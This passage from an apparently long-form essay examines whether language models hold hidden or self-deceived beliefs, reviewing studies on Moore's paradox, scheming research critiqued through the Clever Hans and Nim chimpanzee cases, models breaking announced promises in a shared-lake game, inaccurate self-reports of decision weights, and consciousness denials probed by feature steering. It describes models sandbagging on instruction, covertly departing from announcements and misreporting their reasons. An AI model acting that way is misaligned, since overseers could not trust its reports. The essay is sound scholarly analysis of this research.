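Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Assertion and Belief* with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since people are often unaware that it is raining, but it is absurd to say, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The 12 models in the study largely identified such sentences as odd, and were much more likely to accept one if the speaker was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. When the models reasoned before answering, the worksheet raised acceptance by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

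Another test suggests that this result doesn't come from an understanding of how speech relates to belief. It involves a woman who has good evidence that it is raining but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what they would assert in her position, the models chose only "it isn't raining". When asked who might utter Moore's odd sentence, they answered that it could be someone like her. They weren't using what they would say themselves to interpret other speakers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time.

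A philosophy student would also mention Moore, and nobody would conclude from this that she has no beliefs. The mismatch between speaking and interpreting is better evidence, but it shows only that we can learn little from a model's fluent talk about belief. It does not show whether the model has information about kidney patients or Bird Labs that guides what it does.

### The chimpanzee and the horse

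Impressive behaviour has fooled scientists before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded and analysed all of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, but he was responding to his trainer's unintentional cues.

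Nim's longest "sentence" was a 16-sign request for an orange. Before Terrace, researchers hadn't seriously asked what they would expect to see if the apes were just making signs until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found similar faults in research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that people don't want them to have. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. When it did, they presented this as a warning that models may hide what they can do, but the result may show only that models tend to follow instructions. Some later experiments have better controls, such as the free users in the Bird Labs study.

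The demand for the simplest explanation applies to people as well as to models. Mele argues, for example, that a suspicion is enough to explain why Ellen avoids her teacher. Anyone who attributes a hidden belief to Ellen but insists on the simplest explanation for a model needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

One possible reason is that people share a biology. If one person has a certain kind of mental state, others with similar brains probably have it too, but we can't presume the same of a neural network. This is a good reason to think that Ellen has ordinary beliefs, but a weaker reason to think that she has a hidden one, because philosophers still disagree about whether any person has a hidden belief of this kind.

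A person's life history can also show what they had the chance to learn. Ellen sat the quizzes, so she must at least have seen the questions. A model's history is sometimes better documented. Researchers who train a model to have a secret know exactly which examples they gave it, whereas nobody has a complete record of what Ellen saw, heard and forgot.

### Who would be deceiving whom?

Self-deception requires a self. Ellen has the same body, the same memories and the same exam in June whether she is chatting with friends or lying awake at night, but a language model can play a doctor in one conversation and a pirate in the next. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor who convincingly plays a gangster. The character's willingness to hurt people is little evidence of what the actor wants.

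An actor playing Romeo knows that Juliet is alive, but Romeo doesn't, so Romeo isn't deceiving himself when he says that she is dead. Similarly, if a model has learned a fact in training and then plays a character who sincerely denies it, there may be no single subject who both knows the truth and hides it. Summerfield and colleagues also question whether a system with no identity of its own can pretend to be something else.

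But a model, unlike a person, can also be run again from exactly the same point. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times without committing to a figure, then continued from each piece of reasoning several times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had continued. Two copies of one model can therefore start with the same evidence and reach different degrees of belief just by thinking it over differently.

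This lets researchers return a model to the moment before it answered a question, offer it a bet instead, and repeat this a thousand times. They can also run a version of the model that never learned the secret and count how often it behaves the same way. They can therefore measure both probabilities in the likelihood ratio. For Ellen, the doctoral student who threw her drink, both are guesses, because nobody can return her to the moment before she announced that she would finish her dissertation and offer her a bet instead.

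### What "unconscious" could mean for a model

Calling a language model's knowledge of a fact "unconscious" might mean only that the fact doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. It might mean that the fact affects the model's choices but the model can't report it when asked. Or it might mean that the fact plays no part in the model's experience, which assumes that the model has experiences.

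Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied what models leave out of their reasoning. They had nine models play six simple games, including one in which three players share a lake. Each player can catch up to five fish, but if the total is more than nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. In the prompt, the researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In one case, GPT-5-nano had announced that it would catch one fish but caught five. It explained that the others were catching none, so the lake was safe, and didn't mention its announcement.

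Another model scored the explanations for 20,428 of these broken promises by how much awareness they expressed. Half never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change from it. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms. The remaining 16% used words such as "break promise" or discussed the strategy behind the change. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of a payoff than deliberate deception.

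That conclusion depends heavily on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which left out the announcement more than 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left it out about a quarter of the time. For five of the nine models, most explanations contained at least a neutral acknowledgement. The records may also contain errors, since one published example lists a model as catching five fish although its reasoning ends by recommending none.

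Even where the models were silent, they weren't ignorant in the ordinary sense, because the announcement was in the prompt they had just processed. If a man tells his friends he will have the salad, then orders steak and explains that he was hungry, we wouldn't conclude that he had forgotten about the salad. The researchers had asked for only brief reasoning, and some companies filter the reasoning outsiders can see. Shi and colleagues note that their method can't detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

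The models also had little reason to mention the announcements. The researchers had assigned them, so no model had really promised anything, and the instructions told the models to maximise their payout. A better test would change only the model's own announcement. If the model catches five fish whatever it has announced, the announcement probably isn't affecting its choice. If the catch changes with the announcement, the model is using that information even when it doesn't mention it.

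### Denials about one's own mind

People can also be sincerely wrong about what guides them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations come up with a plausible reason, much as an outsider would, instead of observing the causes of their choices.

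The shoppers had no obvious motive to hide the effect of position from themselves, so this was ignorance rather than self-deception. The researchers could tell that the denials were wrong because they had set up the table.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found something similar in language models. In one task, a model had to choose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to the treatment. The researchers worked out from the model's earlier choices how much weight it gave to each quality. Across this and two other subjects, these weights correctly predicted 80% of new choices. But the quality a model named as most important was the one with the largest weight only 61% of the time.

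The models weren't naming qualities at random, since they almost never named the symmetry of the packaging when the researchers substituted it for durability. Some of the mismatches may also be the researchers' mistakes, because their weights predicted one choice in five incorrectly. Still, the models seem to have had only partial access to what drove their decisions. That is closer to an unconscious influence than leaving an announcement out of a short explanation is.

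When a model denies having experiences, researchers cannot check the denial directly, as they could check people's explanations in the stocking experiment. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, looked for indirect evidence. They told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the seven models almost never reported an experience under ordinary conditions. After the focusing instructions, all seven did so in 66% to 100% of trials.

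Berg and colleagues then altered the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they suppressed features related to deception and role-play, and in 16% when they amplified them. They suggest that, taken at face value, this means the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

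Without the focusing instructions, the model never claimed to have an experience, whichever way the researchers altered the features. If its everyday denials were lies that depended on these features, suppressing the features should have changed those answers, but they stayed the same. Berg and colleagues use this result to argue that they hadn't simply switched off the model's training to deny consciousness, but it also leaves little evidence that the everyday denials conceal anything.

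The instructions may also have worked like the cues that Nim's trainers gave. The instructions told the model to stay with "the present state" and to avoid abstract, third-person explanations, which ruled out the usual way of saying no. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might draw on human descriptions of inner life without representing this as role-play. In that case, suppressing the role-play features wouldn't stop the model from using those descriptions.

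In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) read activations instead of altering them. They asked models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters dozens of questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" The models consistently said that people are conscious and that they themselves aren't. The researchers had trained probes on questions with known answers, sometimes after telling the model to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. The probes were meant to detect what a model takes to be true rather than what it is about to say. They gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

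The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Kaiser and Enderby asked plain questions, and Berg's Llama model also denied having experiences when nobody had told it to focus on itself. But the probes might only be detecting the popular opinion that language models aren't conscious. Even if they detect what a model believes about its own experience, the model could be as wrong about that as the shoppers were about the stockings.
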